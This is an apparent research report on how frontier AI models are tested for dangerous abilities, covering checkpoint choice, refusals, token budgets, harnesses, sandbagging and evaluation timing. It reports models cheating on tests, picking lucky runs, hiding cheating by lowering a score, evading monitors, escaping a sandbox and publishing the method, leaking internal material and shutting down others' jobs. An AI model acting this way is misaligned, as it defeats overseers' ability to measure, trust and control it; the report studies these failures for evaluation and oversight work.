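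On the automated tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over the previous model, Mythos 5, but the biology experts who had worked with both models rated it equal to Mythos 5 or worse. One possible explanation is that the experts had a weaker version than the one that took some of the automated tests. The automated tests might instead measure skills that make little difference to an expert's work, or the discrepancy might be noise. Expert ratings also varied in chemistry, where two experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

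By contrast, one exercise gave teams of biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. If the earlier snapshot they used narrowed the gap between generalists and specialists this much, the released model can probably narrow it at least as much.

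Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, which is close to what vetted customers will receive. The model answered the questions, so testers didn't have to go back to an older version.

### Refusals and two checkpoints of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. It ran all its scored tests on the more recent one, Checkpoint 2. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. SecureBio mostly describes these conversations without separating the two checkpoints, so its account gives little evidence of whether Checkpoint 2 was more capable.

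Checkpoint 2 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a question-and-answer test. This was higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and every human expert who had taken the test. It refused none of the questions. On three other question sets, covering molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare expert knowledge, it refused at most 4.9%.

Tests in which the model had to carry out a task were less conclusive. ABLE, one of these tests, has nine tasks in which a model uses specialised biological software to design proteins, and Checkpoint 2 refused often on most of them. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, the model seemed about as good as other leading models, but so few runs remained that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions. Refusals also kept SecureBio's virologists from finding the limits of the models' knowledge in conversation. Turning off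 the content filters had not removed the refusals trained into the model itself. Avoiding those would have required a helpful-only version.

Refusals also make it hard to compare checkpoints, because the result depends on how the tester counts them. Suppose an early and a later checkpoint each get 20 runs at a task, and each succeeds in 75% of the runs it attempts. The early one refuses 4 times and the later one, after more safety training, refuses 16 times. Both score 75% if the tester excludes refusals, but if the tester counts refusals as failures, the early checkpoint scores 60% and the later one 15%.

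| How the tester counts refusals | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 60% | 15% |
| Left out | 75% | 75% |
| As successes | 80% | 95% |

The two checkpoints are equally capable, but the later one looks far weaker under the first method and stronger under the last. Leaving refusals out gives the right answer here, although the later checkpoint's 75% comes from only four runs and is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. This method can also mislead if the model refuses the hardest or easiest questions. On the human pathogens test, Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, answered fewer than a tenth of the questions but beat Checkpoint 2 when refusals were left out.

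Testers use all three methods. SecureBio reports some results twice, once counting refusals as failures and once leaving them out. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its own biology tests to get a cautious upper bound. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, it warned that some very large jumps in score came mostly from safety training that made the model refuse more, rather than from greater ability.

A model can refuse a request and still give some help. On one ABLE task, SecureBio recorded a refusal in every run, yet the model still earned points because it offered a harmless alternative and then worked through it in a way that met many of the original criteria. A tester who automatically scored every refusal as zero would have missed this.

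### How the cards name the checkpoint

By 2025, several developers were running their final safety tests on the version they released, which was an improvement on how o1 was tested, though the details still vary. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a default much like Anthropic's, and the two companies make similar exceptions for outsiders.

| Card | Developer's own tests | Version given to outside evaluators |
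|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 (later edition) | Dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint; most refusal tests on the release | Near-final checkpoint |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Final deployed checkpoint unless the card states otherwise | "Early snapshot" |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Final snapshot unless the card specifies otherwise; several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only one | "Different iterations", with refusal training, without it or both |

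Anthropic seems to have kept its default for the next pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as the same underlying model, like the previous pair. The default appears in the opening section of the Mythos 5.1 card, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between that section of the new card and earlier versions.

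A default of this kind is reliable only if reports label the exceptions. xAI reports Grok 4.20's dangerous abilities "before safeguards are implemented", and it counts refusal training among its safeguards. It may have tested the final model with the filters switched off, or it may have tested a version from before refusal training, which was not the final deployed checkpoint. This affects how to interpret the score of 0.54 on the Virology Capabilities Test, because refusals may have lowered it if xAI tested the final model.

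Even the final checkpoint can differ from the product that people use. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents, but xAI tested dangerous abilities only in the single-agent mode. Both modes may use the same weights, but several agents working together could complete a task that one agent can't. xAI ran a few tests in both modes and got mostly similar results, though none of those tests measured dangerous abilities.

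Outside evaluators are the most likely to receive an early version because they need time to work before the launch, so they often know least about the version the public will use. xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot to test its refusals and audit it for deception, but the card doesn't include their findings.

### Running the same tests on both versions

Developers could settle much of this by running the same tests on the early checkpoint and the released model and publishing both sets of scores. For many automated tests, this would take little extra work. One of Anthropic's tests for novel weapons asks a model to work out what makes some RNA sequences score higher than others, and then to design better ones. Each model gets eight attempts of at most two hours of tool use each, so adding the snapshot that the experts used would have taken at most 16 more hours of tool use. Anthropic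 would have had a figure to support the word "representative" if the snapshot had matched the final model, and readers would have had reason to give less weight to the experts' reassurance if it had done clearly worse.

An early checkpoint and the final model have to be tested in the same way for their scores to be comparable. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old software and 0.55 with the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed even though neither model had changed. A developer that compared an early checkpoint's old score with the final model's new one could mistake a three- or four-point difference caused by the software for a change in the model.

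Repeated runs make it possible to detect small differences between checkpoints. SecureBio ran the 322 virology questions at least ten times and reports Checkpoint 2's score to within 0.3 percentage points. If the other checkpoint's score were as precise, a two-point gap on the same questions would be too large to attribute to chance.

Refusals are harder to deal with, because the early version is often helpful-only and the released one is not. If the released model scores lower, it may be less capable or just refuse more. The cleanest solution is to also make a helpful-only version of the final checkpoint. Comparing the two helpful-only versions would show roughly what the later training added, and comparing the final helpful-only version with the released model would show how much refusals lower the score. A developer without time for this could use tasks that neither the early version nor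 the released model refuses. The RNA test is a good candidate, because Anthropic was able to run it on the final model.

Expert sessions are too expensive to repeat in full, but a few experts could work with both versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. Comparing each expert's own two ratings would keep differences in strictness between experts from affecting the result. Suppose an expert's ratings of two equally good versions typically differ by one point on the scale from 0 to 4 (a standard deviation of 1). Six experts could then measure the average gap between the versions to within about one point either way, and 18 could measure it to within half a point. One point is the difference between a model that saves an expert time and one that gives specialist-level advice. Six experts would therefore notice only a large change, but their ratings would still be better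 evidence than the developer's assurance.

Outside evaluators could make the comparison too, if developers let them. SecureBio had both GPT-5.5 checkpoints but only about a week to use them, so it made sense to concentrate on the later one. It could repeat its tests on the public model, but OpenAI's content filters could then block many of the questions. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to extend SecureBio's unfiltered access past launch day for long enough to rerun the automated tests.

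## How much ability is still unseen when elicitation stops?

A developer can test the version it releases and still report a score that is too low, because its testers ran out of time, tokens or ideas. Several groups have measured how much this matters by retesting models with larger budgets or better tools. Scores hardly changed in some of these comparisons and more than doubled in others.

### Larger token budgets

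The most systematic evidence comes from token budgets, because testers can raise them without developing new techniques. A larger budget improved performance by up to 59% in the simulated network attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Budget size can also affect whether a model seems able to do a task at all. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulations, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could.

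Even 100 million tokens may be too few to show a model's full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the simulation's 32 steps each of five models completed with that budget. Three models were still improving when the budget ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score below the maximum.

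Shorter hacking tasks show the same pattern. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

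The token budget also changes estimates of the longest task a model can manage. AISI calculates how long a hacking task can take a person before a leading model's chance of success falls below 80%. The limit is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, as the trend among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

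AISI attributes this to task length. If a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens to solve it. A fixed token budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, and real attacks resemble long tasks more than short ones.

Ability can also go unseen because the tasks are too easy. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the same set, even with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget can't reveal much more on tasks a model already passes, so measuring the rest of its ability would take harder tasks.

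### Where more tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple harness and ten runs at each task, and let them submit new answers until the budget ran out. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The table compares results at the usual published budget and the larger one, and separately shows how much the models gained from being able to answer more than once.

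| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
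| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

Tokens can still matter in software despite the small gains there. The usual budgets for those two benchmarks are already large, and AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing, but the models did much better when they could revise their answers, so a score that has stopped improving with more tokens may still improve with another kind of effort.

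These gains are somewhat generous, because each run received credit for its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Models often did this on HealthBench, and their scores fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer. Crediting the best answer is more realistic for cyber tests than for biology tests, because someone breaking into a network can see which attempt worked, but someone following a model's laboratory advice can't easily tell which of three answers is correct.

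Researchers disagree about how soon extra tokens stop helping. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period, although that number has grown over time. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the blogger joelbkr recalls that his team expected models' scores on RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering tasks, to level off quickly with more attempts, but the scores kept rising as the team collected more data. The two findings are compatible if every curve flattens eventually, but the RE-Bench team's mistake is a reason not to assume a plateau without measuring it.

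### Better harnesses

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a session as it grows longer. A harness without compaction would have made the model look weaker than it was. McFadyen and colleagues used a version that replaces earlier turns with a summary written by the model.

A harness can change a result more than a new model generation does. In one of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research, a model must make a kernel, a piece of low-level code, run as fast as possible. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours.

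| Model | Standard harness | Experimental harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252-fold | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190-fold | 427-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399-fold | Not reported |

Opus 4.6 missed the 8-hour mark with the standard harness and did worse than the model it replaced. But with the experimental harness, it passed the 40-hour mark and beat the standard score of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model released two months later. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extrapolating from the standard harness's results. Without a score for Mythos Preview in the experimental harness, readers can't tell how much more that model could have done.

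Some Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview every day suspected that better tools would bring out considerably more ability. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. The survey is weak evidence about what Mythos Preview can do.

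Outside testers had even less time to look for unseen ability. One group asked an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. The snapshot found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The card attributes the missed insight partly to poor research judgment and partly to lack of time, since each experiment took so long that the model could run only a few. The group described its results as a lower bound.

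### Errors that Anthropic found late

A score can also level off because the test software limits the model. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that capped models' context, the text they can take into account at once, at 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. It reran the research tests for Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores, which did not change its earlier conclusions. Anthropic also found that it had marked some correct answers wrong on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so some of its earlier Cybench scores may have been too low.

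Anthropic does not list the oversights, found late, that could have led it to underestimate the model or to rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. The context bug is the most likely example of an oversight that could have led to underestimation, and the Cybench errors may be another.

The oversight about reasoning is probably one that Anthropic describes in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In about 8% of training sessions of one type, the software that graded the model's work could also see the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out what the grader would dislike, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic doesn't know whether this happened. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*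 that the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two earlier models. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It does not think the errors it found pose significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but says its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

A stopping rule would not have caught these faults. A team could search for 28 days as planned, see the score level off and stop, without realising that the software had cut every long run short.

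### How to score a model that cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR faced this decision when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

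| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same. None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure makes the model look too weak if it could also have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although in a test of hacking, breaking into hidden files may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability.

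METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. The conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

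The same problem had already affected an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR's first estimate for it was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and took out the cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A developer that expects a low score has more reason to look for cheating than for correct answers marked wrong, as happened on Cybench.

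### A model that kept running the same code

Models can also stop selectively. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It noted a typical running time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 as a "NEW BEST".

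Taken alone, the new record suggested that the code had improved by 1.4%, but it came from a lucky run that was about two standard deviations faster than the typical one. If the timing errors were independent and normally distributed, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of 160 runs would be that fast. One such result appears in the model's notes as a "lucky measurement".

This is the selection effect in the five-checkpoint example, except that a model did the selecting. The model was trying to get the best result, so its error made the code look better than it was. A model running dangerous-capability tests for a developer could make the opposite error if it learned that the developer preferred low scores. Developers that let models run their tests therefore need to apply the same stopping rule to the models as to their staff, and keep the full list of runs. Anthropic could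 see what had happened only because the model had labelled its experiments honestly, giving many of them names such as "grind" and "finalgrind".

### When to call a score a lower bound

In May 2026, OpenAI advised outside evaluators to say clearly that a score is only a lower bound if it is still rising after they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible. It added that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". Evidence from AISI's cyber tests strongly supports this advice, but the advice leaves several decisions to the evaluator.

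OpenAI does not define "still rising", but McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if its slope at the end is below 1 percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate the slope by dividing the gain over the second half of the budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. They draw separate curves for runs with and without feedback, so each curve has five runs per task. With 100 tasks, one extra success in the second half adds 0.2 points, which gives a slope of 0.7 and counts as flat, while two give a slope of 1.3 and count as rising. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. One or two lucky runs can therefore decide whether a score counts as levelled off, so evaluators should report the number of runs alongside that result.

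Readers also can't tell from the words "lower bound" how far the model might be from a threshold. Suppose a model scores 0.70 at 50 million tokens, the threshold is 0.80, and each doubling of the token budget adds 0.05. The model will reach the threshold after two more doublings, at 200 million tokens, which many attackers could afford. If each doubling adds only 0.005, it will need twenty doublings, or about 52 trillion tokens. The 0.70 is a lower bound in both cases, but only the first case is alarming, and readers need to know the gain per doubling to tell them apart.

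A flat curve is not an upper bound on ability either, because it describes only one harness and a better one may start a new rise, as the kernel test showed. A rising score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. The first estimate for GPT-5.4, 13 hours, was more than twice METR's figure after it removed the cheating. OpenAI asks evaluators to check for cheating, answers leaked in advance and broken tasks, but evaluators who call a score a lower bound should also say whether they have already corrected for these problems.

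OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which may be the most useful figure for judging danger. On AISI's hacking tasks, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If a model succeeds in only 5% of such runs, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 for one success, so a low success rate alone can understate the danger. AISI also uses the cost per success to choose a budget. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed.

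### Models that underperform on purpose

All these methods assume that the model is trying. But a model might hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance because a high score would lead the developer to restrict or retrain it. Suppose a model could score 0.86 but never goes above 0.56, even with better prompts and larger budgets. After a few weeks, the testers conclude that the search has reached a plateau. A model that really can't do better would produce the same scores, so no stopping rule that uses only scores can distinguish the two, however long testing continues.

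Testers therefore need other evidence. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos Preview for refusals or deliberate mistakes. Researchers then read the 20 most suspicious passages and found one possible case. The model had obtained the correct answers to a forecasting task by a forbidden method and could have submitted an almost perfect result, but it chose a somewhat worse one because it reasoned that a perfect score might look like cheating. It was trying to hide the cheating rather than its ability, and its result was still far better than the task required. But the case shows that a model can choose its score based on how an inspector might see it. In four other cases, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it and accepted a lower score. This is good behaviour, but it also makes the score harder to interpret.

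Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 more directly by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or cause some of its knowledge to be removed. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the threat. The good scores are reassuring, but they don't show what the model would do without that suspicion.

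Training a model on the task itself is a stronger check, because it gives the model a direct incentive to do well. Anthropic did not do this for its tests of whether Mythos Preview could act covertly, and says it therefore can't rule out sandbagging in those tests. It considers sandbagging unlikely, partly because most of the scores fit the trend from earlier models. It also warns that on some tests, this kind of training can teach a model to do better than it ever would in real use. The other main source of evidence is the model's written reasoning, which is one reason it matters that a training error exposed that reasoning to graders.

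### Publishing the whole curve

The best way to find out how much ability a test has missed is to publish the score at every level of effort, along with the point where testing stopped. This takes little extra work when effort is measured in tokens. Testers give each run the largest budget they can afford and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. They can calculate the success rate at every smaller budget from the same runs. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

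This kind of curve leaves out the testers' work. A developer could show that work in a second curve, with the best score after each day of elicitation and a note of what changed when the score jumped. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests a way to combine the two curves by plotting a model's score against expenditure, usually in money. Tokens and staff time both cost money, so they can go on the same axis. Readers could then see whether another $10,000 would probably have changed the verdict, and compare that sum with what an attacker might spend.

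For the kernel test, such a plot would have shown Opus 4.6 at 190-fold until somebody tried the experimental harness, and at 427-fold afterwards. Nobody could have predicted the jump from it. But if developers published these curves for every model, outsiders could measure how often and by how much a new method raises a score that seemed to have levelled off, and use that record to judge how large a safety margin a developer needs. Outsiders can't compile that record now, because most system cards give only the final score.

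## Do the tests come before the decisions they inform?

A test result can't change a decision the developer has already made. For each model, a developer decides whether to keep training it, let staff use it, or share it with selected outsiders, and when to release it. A developer can stop an April release because of a test in March, but that test comes too late to keep the model from staff who began using it in February.

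### Claude Mythos Preview, from first use to publication

Anthropic has described this sequence in unusual detail for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, it saw early signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it withheld a model from general staff use until a safety review was finished. Previously, staff could use a snapshot once tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, a small group had 24 hours to look for signs that the model might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

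Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks at once. They replayed a week of staff requests to coding agents, tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys, and checked whether it deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes made up steps in its work. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

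This test came before the decision, and the leaders could have said no, but the test missed the worst behaviour. In later use and testing, early versions of the model posted internal material on a public page and shut down every user's evaluation jobs when asked to end one. In a test of whether it could break out of a secured computer, one version succeeded and then, without being asked, published details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and says it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed them internally.

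Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor has trouble faking very long sessions, a small group can't reproduce the variety of real use, and a one-day limit drew attention to the most blatant failures. The behaviour was also rare, with clear attempts to hide a broken rule appearing in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At exactly that rate, testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's standard behavioural audit has 2,300 sessions, which would give a chance of about 2%. The audit's scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the real chance is probably higher, but even a week-long review could easily miss something this rare.

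Anthropic therefore found these problems through internal use, which it had to allow before it could learn from it. It still used the results to adjust the training several times, and it has not seen the same severe behaviour in the final version. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot. It could also open internal use in stages, starting with few permissions, and use the results of each stage to decide on the next.

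METR's test came next. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had an early version for a limited time in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic used METR's findings in its risk assessment before the release, but METR added the time horizon to its public list only on 8 May, a month after the system card, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

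| Date in 2026 | Event | Decisions the result could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 24 February | 24-hour review | Internal use, further training, release |
| From 24 February | Staff use the model under monitoring | Staff permissions, further training, release |
| March | METR tests an early version | Release, and possibly further training |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the card and offers the model to selected partners | Wider release, later models |
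| 8 May | METR publishes its time horizon | Wider release, later models |

Anthropic had not yet made its release decision when the most important results arrived. It had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Largely because of this, it offered the model only to organisations that would use it for cyber defence, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Some outside pilot users had already received earlier versions before the system card was published.

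METR's result came in time to inform decisions, but it was for an early version of the model. Ho, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version that partners received. Testing earlier leaves more decisions open, but the model tested is less like the one people will use.

### How long outside evaluators get

Complaints about rushed testing go back several years. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the launch that May, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

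In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, whereas one tester had had six months with GPT-4. A tester of GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper relied heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. This is plausible for automated tests, but automation doesn't obviously replace exploration that took people two months.

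METR's experience with GPT-4.5 fits the second account. METR received an earlier checkpoint about a week before the model's release on 27 February 2025. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluation to the day of the release. SecureBio had a similar amount of time with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but its access ended two weeks before the release, so OpenAI had time to act on the findings.

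METR's two most recent access windows of known length are longer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It reports the same for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). METR (2026) dates its observations for Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before it published them.

| Evaluator and model | Access | Version and date of release or report | Source |
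|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4.5 | About a week before release | Earlier checkpoint; released 27 February 2025 | METR for the date |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview | A limited window in March 2026 | Early version; offered to partners 7 April | The Decoder |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Two pre-release checkpoints; released 23 April | SecureBio for the access |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | METR's summary published 1 September 2026 | METR |
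| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | Released 22 September 2026 | METR |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Observations dated 23 September 2026 | Early snapshot; METR's summary published 9 November | METR |

Ten business days (two calendar weeks) is enough for one time-horizon measurement, but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a single measurement. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must check suspicious runs for cheating.

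METR did less testing in these short windows. It tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests. This is a sensible way to use a short window, but it means that most of the evidence comes from the company being evaluated.

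More time would not solve every problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks could not establish one, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. Another month of access would have helped only if METR had used it to write those tasks.

Outsiders don't always have to work with an early version, either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer restrictions. The early Mythos 5.2 snapshot had the advantage of letting METR report, weeks before publication, that the snapshot was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

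### What the UK AI Security Institute says it needs

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, AISI asks for enough time to test a model thoroughly, check the results and report to the developer before release. It also asks for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to fine-tune the model, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. These requests affect timing too, because evaluators lose part of a short testing window if the model refuses their questions or they have to work out for themselves how to run it.

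AISI describes three tiers of testing, where a worrying result in one tier leads to the next. The first tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. In the second, specialists spend one to two weeks on tailored elicitation and new attacks. The third can include full expert sessions and trials with human participants, and can take several weeks.

Suppose the tiers take one, two and four weeks. A model that causes no concern in the first tier needs one week of testing, while a model that goes through all three needs seven. If access lasts two weeks, the evaluators finish testing the first model but get only halfway through the second tier with the other. A fixed window is therefore most likely to be too short for the most dangerous models. An adaptive plan could prevent this by extending access, and if necessary delaying the release, whenever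 one tier triggers the next.

To save time, AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the report, before it receives a model. It calls this preregistration, although it leaves the final prompts and set-up open because it can settle those only by working with the model. It is also considering running most of its tests on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar to the one the developer will release. AISI acknowledges that how to define "similar" is an open scientific question. A developer that uses a proxy should at least keep a few days before release to repeat the most important tests on the final model.

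### Reports that came after release

A report published after a release can describe tests done before it. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that investigates questions on the web, for its Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, on 25 February. According to the card, OpenAI tested the model throughout development, ran a final round of checks before launch, and did more testing before offering the tool to a wider group. By this account, tests came before both release decisions, although the card wasn't yet available to the first users.

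Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that it considered the first release experimental. Customers may expect faults because of that label, but it makes no difference to somebody who wants to misuse the model.

In both cases, the delay meant that outsiders could not tell whether the company had finished its tests before launch and was slow to write them up, or was still testing after launch. The deep research card does at least state that the tests came before launch.

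In several important releases of 2026, the main report was no longer late. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on the day it announced the model. METR's summary for Opus 5.5, which comes from the model's system card, appeared on release day. OpenAI published its main cyber findings on GPT-6 Astra two days before release and promised the system card at launch. That gave outsiders enough time to read the findings but hardly enough to check them.

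Outside reviews still tend to come later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work is dated 11 February. The review by METR (2026) is dated 12 March, five weeks after the release. By then Anthropic had given METR a revised version of the report, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match.

A late review can still be useful, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. But the company can't undo harm that has already happened, and it can't take back weights it has published. Reviews therefore need to come earliest for models with downloadable weights.

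### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

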